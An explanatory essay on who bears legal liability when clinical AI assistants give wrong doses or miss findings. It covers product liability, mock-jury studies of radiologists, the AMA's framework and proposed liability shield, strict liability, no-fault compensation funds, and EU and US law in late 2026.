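Product liability concerns the product more than anyone's conduct. American law recognizes three kinds of defect. In a manufacturing defect, one item differs from its design, like a soda bottle with broken glass inside, and the maker is liable however careful it was. This category hardly fits an AI assistant, since every hospital runs the same model and the model worked as built. In a design defect, the whole product line is unreasonably dangerous. Many states require the injured person to show that a safer design was practical, which makes these cases resemble negligence cases. The third kind is a missing or inadequate warning.

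The woman's best claim is probably that the assistant's design was defective. The developer could have made it copy doses from a drug database instead of generating them, and she could call an expert to testify that this would have been cheap. Her claim that the developer failed to warn is weaker, because makers of prescription drugs and devices can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is expected to tell the patient what matters. If courts extend that rule to assistants, a line telling doctors to verify every dose might be enough.

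A developer can also use its contract to shift responsibility to doctors. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes a wrongful death case in Alabama in which the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. But Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies which design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

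### The same answer at home

Now suppose the doctor prescribed correctly, but the woman loses the label at home. She asks a chatbot how often to take her tablets, and it wrongly answers "once a day". No clinician approved that answer, so she has no malpractice claim. The company can no longer argue that a doctor should have caught the mistake or that it warned her through a doctor.

It can also point to its terms of use, which probably state that the chatbot does not give medical advice, and argue that she should have rung the pharmacy. Most American states reduce damages by the injured person's share of the fault, so if a jury put hers at 30%, a $1 million award would fall to $700,000. In many states she would get nothing if she was mostly to blame.

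The company might also argue that it gave her information, not a product. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what to eat. The judges held that the ideas in a book are not a product. Earlier courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the judges said those cases were different because a chart is a technical tool, more like a compass.

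A chatbot that gives a dose has something in common with both. It produces text, but the woman used it like a measuring instrument, and no human author had expressed any ideas about her tablets. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. On that approach, the woman should base her claim on how the chatbot generates doses rather than on the sentence she read.

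Morally, the case against the company is stronger than in the hospital version, because she had less chance of spotting the error than a doctor would have had, and the company knew that people like her ask such questions. She may still find it harder to get compensation, because she can't claim against a doctor or hospital, who usually carry insurance for such errors.

### Mock juries and a missed brain bleed

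Most malpractice cases settle privately or take years to reach a verdict, so researchers have used mock jurors to study how AI affects blame. Michael Bernstein, who led the experiment with sham AI results on chest X-rays, published the best-known study in 2025. Its 1,334 participants were American adults whose primary language was English, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*.

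Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after delayed treatment. Some participants heard nothing about AI. Others learned that an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some of these also learned the AI's error rate. The table gives results for the brain bleed.

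| What the mock jurors learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50.0% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors heard how often its negative results are wrong | About a third |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist did about 17 percentage points worse when she contradicted a correct AI than when she had no AI, but only about six points better when the AI made the same mistake. On these figures, an AI makes a missed bleed harder to defend, on average, if it catches more than about a quarter of the bleeds she misses. In the Moscow study of brain scans, the AI had flagged all 12 of the bleeds that the radiologists missed. A radiologist using such an AI might miss fewer bleeds but find each miss much harder to defend.

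Bernstein and his colleagues then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects perceived liability. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* covers this follow-up, published in Nature Health in March 2026. In both versions of the case, the AI flagged the scan, the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage after receiving a drug that is dangerous when there is bleeding. Some participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and others read that the radiologist had looked twice, before and after seeing it.

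The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient after a single read, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two. Penn State describes the single-read group as "almost 50% more likely" to do so, but the increase is 41%. The gap is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 33, so the effect is probably real but could be half that size.

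When the radiologist read the scan twice, blame fell to about the level for a radiologist working without AI in the earlier study. This gives doctors a legal reason to form their own opinion before consulting an AI, but the medical benefit of doing so is still unproven, and it adds time to every scan. Rereading only the disputed scans would take far less time, but nobody seems to have tested how jurors would judge it.

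The danger is that radiologists will stop disagreeing with AI. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, told Penn State that contradicting AI has become too risky, and that patients then suffer the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary follow-up. If the radiologists in Moscow had been too frightened to overrule the AI, they would have reported hundreds of bleeds that weren't there. Such a report could keep a patient whose stroke was caused by a clot from getting the drug that dissolves it.

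### Telling jurors the error rate

The false omission rate is the share of an AI's negative results that are wrong, and the false discovery rate is the share of its positive results that are wrong. Which rate is relevant depends on whether the AI flagged a problem. On the hypothetical chest pain line, the assistant's false omission rate is only 0.65%, but its false discovery rate is 81%, because 190 of the 235 callers it flags have no emergency. A nurse sued for wrongly overruling a flag would want the jury to know the false discovery rate.

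In the 2025 study, disclosing the AI's false omission rate helped the radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed, cutting support for the patient from half to a third. Disclosing error rates also reduced the penalty for disagreeing with a correct AI, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports.

Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and judge doctors less harshly once they know that it makes mistakes. That makes sense when the AI was right and the radiologist overruled it. It is less convincing when both missed the bleed, because jurors already knew that the AI had made a mistake. They may instead have reasoned that a bleed missed by even a very accurate AI must have been hard to see. Researchers could test this by varying the error rate they give jurors. If Bernstein is right, a high error rate should excuse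 the radiologist more than a low one. If the bleed's difficulty matters more, a low error rate should excuse the radiologist more.

An average error rate could also mislead a real jury. An AI that is wrong on 1% of all negative scans may be wrong on 20% of those with a faint bleed, and the lawsuit concerns only one scan. Publishing error rates could also shift blame instead of reducing it. If the hospital in the methotrexate case knew that its assistant got 1% of doses wrong and still switched off the pharmacist's check, that figure would support the doctor's defense and strengthen the case against the hospital. Participants in the experiments were asked only about the radiologist, so the results can't show whether the blame shifted to someone else.

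### From a questionnaire to a verdict

According to AJMC (2026), the follow-up's results may not generalize and can't predict real outcomes, and nobody knows whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI missed the abnormality too.

Mock jurors read a short summary that makes clear what the scan showed, whereas real jurors listen to lawyers and opposing experts for days, often about whether anyone could have seen the bleed and whether an earlier diagnosis would have changed the outcome. Patients have historically won only around a quarter of American malpractice trials, far below even the lowest mock-jury figure for the brain bleed. The differences between groups are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

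Those differences could also grow or shrink when jurors talk to each other. If 12 people from the follow-up sat on a jury and voted independently, a majority would favour the patient on about 94% of juries after a single read and 47% after two, when another 22% would be tied. If the majority decided the verdict, the 22-point gap between individuals would become a 47-point gap between juries. But real jurors discuss the case before they vote, and many courts require them to be unanimous or nearly so.

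Both experiments also involved images, which a radiologist can judge for herself. Jurors might more easily forgive a doctor who relied on an AI's answer about an unfamiliar drug, or they might think she should have looked it up.

### The doctor as final decision-maker

The traditional view is that whoever signs the prescription is responsible for it. The doctor has examined the patient, can reject the AI assistant's suggestion, and could lose their licence. Patients also know whom to sue. The American Medical Association (AMA) firmly supports the doctor's authority over the AI. According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, AMA policy requires AI tools for diagnosis or prescribing to work with a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician.

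Critics reply that a doctor who signs off on a decision doesn't necessarily control it. Bettelheim reports that the AMA's own examples include an assistant that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The doctor may be unable to check what information the software was given. Bettelheim also cites experts who warn of triage software that misjudges how ill a patient is without the attending doctor knowing. The experiments on checking also showed that doctors can miss most of the errors they are supposed to catch.

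The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and the human operator of an automated system may similarly take the blame for a crash and protect the system's maker.

This criticism is persuasive about triage that the doctor never sees, but much weaker for the methotrexate prescription, where the dose was on the screen and the doctor could have checked it in a minute. A fair rule would have to distinguish between the two, perhaps by whether a competent doctor with the same information and time would have caught the error.

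### The AMA's framework and its shield

On 29 October 2026, the AMA published a framework that divides responsibility between physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy clinical AI. Muoio (2026) notes in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* that the framework builds on the association's recent guidance on how organizations should govern these tools. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA argues physicians shouldn't have to protect patients from AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

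Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, adds that the framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which a customer promises to cover the vendor's losses. If the methotrexate patient won $1 million from the developer, the hospital could have to reimburse the developer, which would then have little financial reason to fix the assistant. Targeting these clauses may do more for patients than anything else in the plan, because it would put the cost on the company that can correct the error everywhere the assistant is used.

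In November, the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. It says a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires physicians to use a particular product should be responsible for that product's harmful errors.

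The obvious objection to the shield is that the AMA wants physicians to stay in charge without being liable for errors. In a June 2026 policy, the AMA had insisted that AI should support physicians' judgment and not replace it. If the assistant's safety depends on that judgment, physicians should presumably be liable for exercising it badly. The shield's effect depends largely on what "as intended" means. If it includes checking the dose, the shield protects only careful doctors, who would often win a negligence case anyway. If clicking "approve" is enough, the shield also protects doctors who were careless.

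Broadly shielding doctors from lawsuits could also make them check less carefully. Suppose an assistant makes 100 dangerous errors a year at one hospital and the doctors catch 60. If shielded doctors catch only 50, the errors that reach patients rise from 40 to 50. At that lower catch rate, the developer would have to eliminate 20 of the original 100 errors to bring the number reaching patients back to 40. That may well be achievable, and the threat of lawsuits may affect doctors' care less than this example assumes. In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, a 2020 review of 37 studies, Michelle Mello and colleagues found that most showed no significant link between a higher risk of liability and better care.

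The rule about required products is hard to apply when a hospital only encourages doctors to use an assistant but schedules so many patients that nobody could manage without it. Those doctors have no more choice than if they had been ordered to use it.

The AMA lobbies for physicians, so its plan unsurprisingly moves costs away from them. The other parties would also rather see the burden fall elsewhere. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because buyers have trouble finding flaws in a "black box". AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told TechNation that placing all the liability on the end user "seems misguided". That objection is reasonable, but it is not an argument for placing none of the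 liability there.

### Making developers pay for every injury

Under strict liability, the developer would pay whenever a defective answer injured someone, however carefully it had tested the model. The injured patient wouldn't have to find a fault inside a model that even its developer can't fully explain. The developer could spread the cost over all its customers through the price, and it would save money every time it prevented an injury. Patients could also be compensated when nobody was negligent, which negligence law doesn't allow.

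Developers warn that such a rule would keep useful products off the market. They are partly right, because the rule makes them pay for wrong answers but not for refusals. Suppose a right answer is worth $200 to the patient and a wrong one costs her $3,800. By the break-even rule, an assistant that can decline at no cost should answer if its chance of error is at most 5%. But a company that earns $1 per answer and pays for every injury will lose money on average unless the chance of error is below about one in 3,800. It would decline nearly all questions with a chance of error between that limit and 5%, although patients would on average be better off with an answer.

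The distortion shrinks as the price of an answer approaches its value to the patient. Hospitals can pay more than people using a free chatbot, so strict liability would probably leave hospital assistants on the market and make free ones refuse often. Those refusals would most hurt people who can't see a doctor. A legislator could reduce the problem by capping damages or by also making companies liable for unreasonable refusals, but a missed benefit is much harder to prove than an overdose.

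### Paying without finding a culprit

Since 1974, New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries without requiring them to prove fault. Patients injured by treatment apply to a public fund and in return generally can't sue for compensation. Sweden's patient insurance is a little narrower, paying mainly for injuries that an experienced specialist could have avoided. That would include the methotrexate overdose, whether the daily dose came from a doctor or from software.

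A fund for AI injuries could work like the American one for vaccines, which is funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease the vaccine prevents. If an assistant seriously injured one patient in every 100,000 answers and the average payment was $300,000, a similar tax would have to be $3 per answer. Patients would get their money sooner, and doctors would have less reason to hide a mistake.

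The main objection to a flat levy is that it charges careful and careless companies the same. Basing each company's levy on its own injury record would fix this, but that requires reliable counts of injuries, which hardly anyone has. Patients would also still have to show that the assistant caused the injury, which is easy for an overdose and very hard for a missing allergy that nobody noticed for years. A fund also has to decide which bad outcomes count as injuries. If an assistant missed a rare cancer that most doctors would also have missed, the patient might receive nothing under Sweden's standard, depending on how the specialist's skill is judged.

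### The law in December 2026

**The European Union** has moved closest to strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, though a substantial update may count as a new product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

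Several provisions would help the methotrexate patient. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she can show that a defect was likely, unless the company rebuts the presumption. The company can't reduce what it owes her because the doctor was also at fault, although it may be able to recover some of the money from the doctor. It also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to her, so a licence like the one in Alabama would not defeat her claim. A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, but confabulation is probably the best-known fault of language models, so that defence looks hopeless here.

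A company's better argument is that a wrong dose is only information. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, and the new directive likewise excludes the mere content of digital files such as e-books. The patient would answer that her complaint concerns the software that generated the dose. Courts will have to decide whether to treat such an error as information or as a defect in the software.

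The directive doesn't cover claims against doctors, which still fall under each country's law. The European Commission had proposed a second directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

**The United States** has no comparable statute, so liability depends mostly on state law. Federal law determines which assistants are medical devices. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it supports a health professional, doesn't analyze medical images or signals, and lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations so that she needn't rely mainly on them. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption for software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

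The exemption relies on doctors to check the software's advice. An assistant that cites its guideline may avoid FDA review because the doctor can open the citation. If she doesn't, the patient's lawyer can argue that she could have. The exemption doesn't cover software for patients, but a general-purpose chatbot may still fall outside the FDA's authority if its maker doesn't intend it for medical use. In November 2024, the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* described generative decision support as largely unregulated unless it meets the definition of a device. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) makes much the same complaint. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI could lead to changes but hasn't yet.

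Two other federal rules affect responsibility. The first requires physicians and hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to identify discrimination by clinical algorithms and reduce the harm it causes. The AMA supported the ban on discrimination but opposed making physicians liable for it. Since 2025, the second rule has required makers of electronic health records to disclose certain facts about the predictive tools they supply. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping much of that requirement, which would leave doctors with less of the information that helped the radiologist's case with mock jurors.

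**Autonomous prescribing** has begun on a small scale. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI from the start-up Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Under the announced terms, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the AI could issue them alone. The company would carry malpractice insurance for the AI, which makes it clearer who pays for errors than most hospital contracts do. The evidence on safety is weaker, because even if doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%, slightly above the 1% ceiling for doses in the earlier example.

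Physicians' groups have resisted the idea. In March 2026, members submitted a resolution to the AMA (2026) that cited Doctronic and asked for model legislation against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, which reports on a policy from November 2026, gives the answer as "Not AI". A licence matters for liability because a state can revoke it. A state can't punish software that way, but it can end a pilot, which would immediately stop all further prescriptions under it.

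### Stopping the next overdose

None of these rules requires anyone to fix the assistant after the woman's overdose, though some make it expensive not to. Before anyone can fix it, somebody has to discover where the daily dose came from. To do that, the hospital needs a record of the doctor's request, the assistant's draft, the model version and any edits, but many records will show only the signed prescription. Without the draft, the overdose looks like an ordinary slip by the doctor, and the developer never hears about it.

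Makers of regulated devices must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, normally within 30 days of learning of them. Makers of software that qualifies for the decision-support exemption have no such duty. A hospital can fill that gap with a contract that requires the developer to accept error reports, search for the same error elsewhere and warn its other customers. Fear of lawsuits discourages doctors from reporting errors, because their reports may be used as evidence against them. Protecting these reports from use in court would be far narrower than the AMA's shield, and patients could still sue using other evidence.

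The hospital can meanwhile block daily methotrexate for arthritis in its prescribing software, which would also catch the mistake when a tired doctor makes it. The developer can fix the error by taking doses from a database, then test the fix. A computer can grade the test because the right answer is known. If the assistant drafts 3,000 methotrexate prescriptions from requests worded the way doctors word them, and never makes the dose daily, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate on such requests is below 0.1%.
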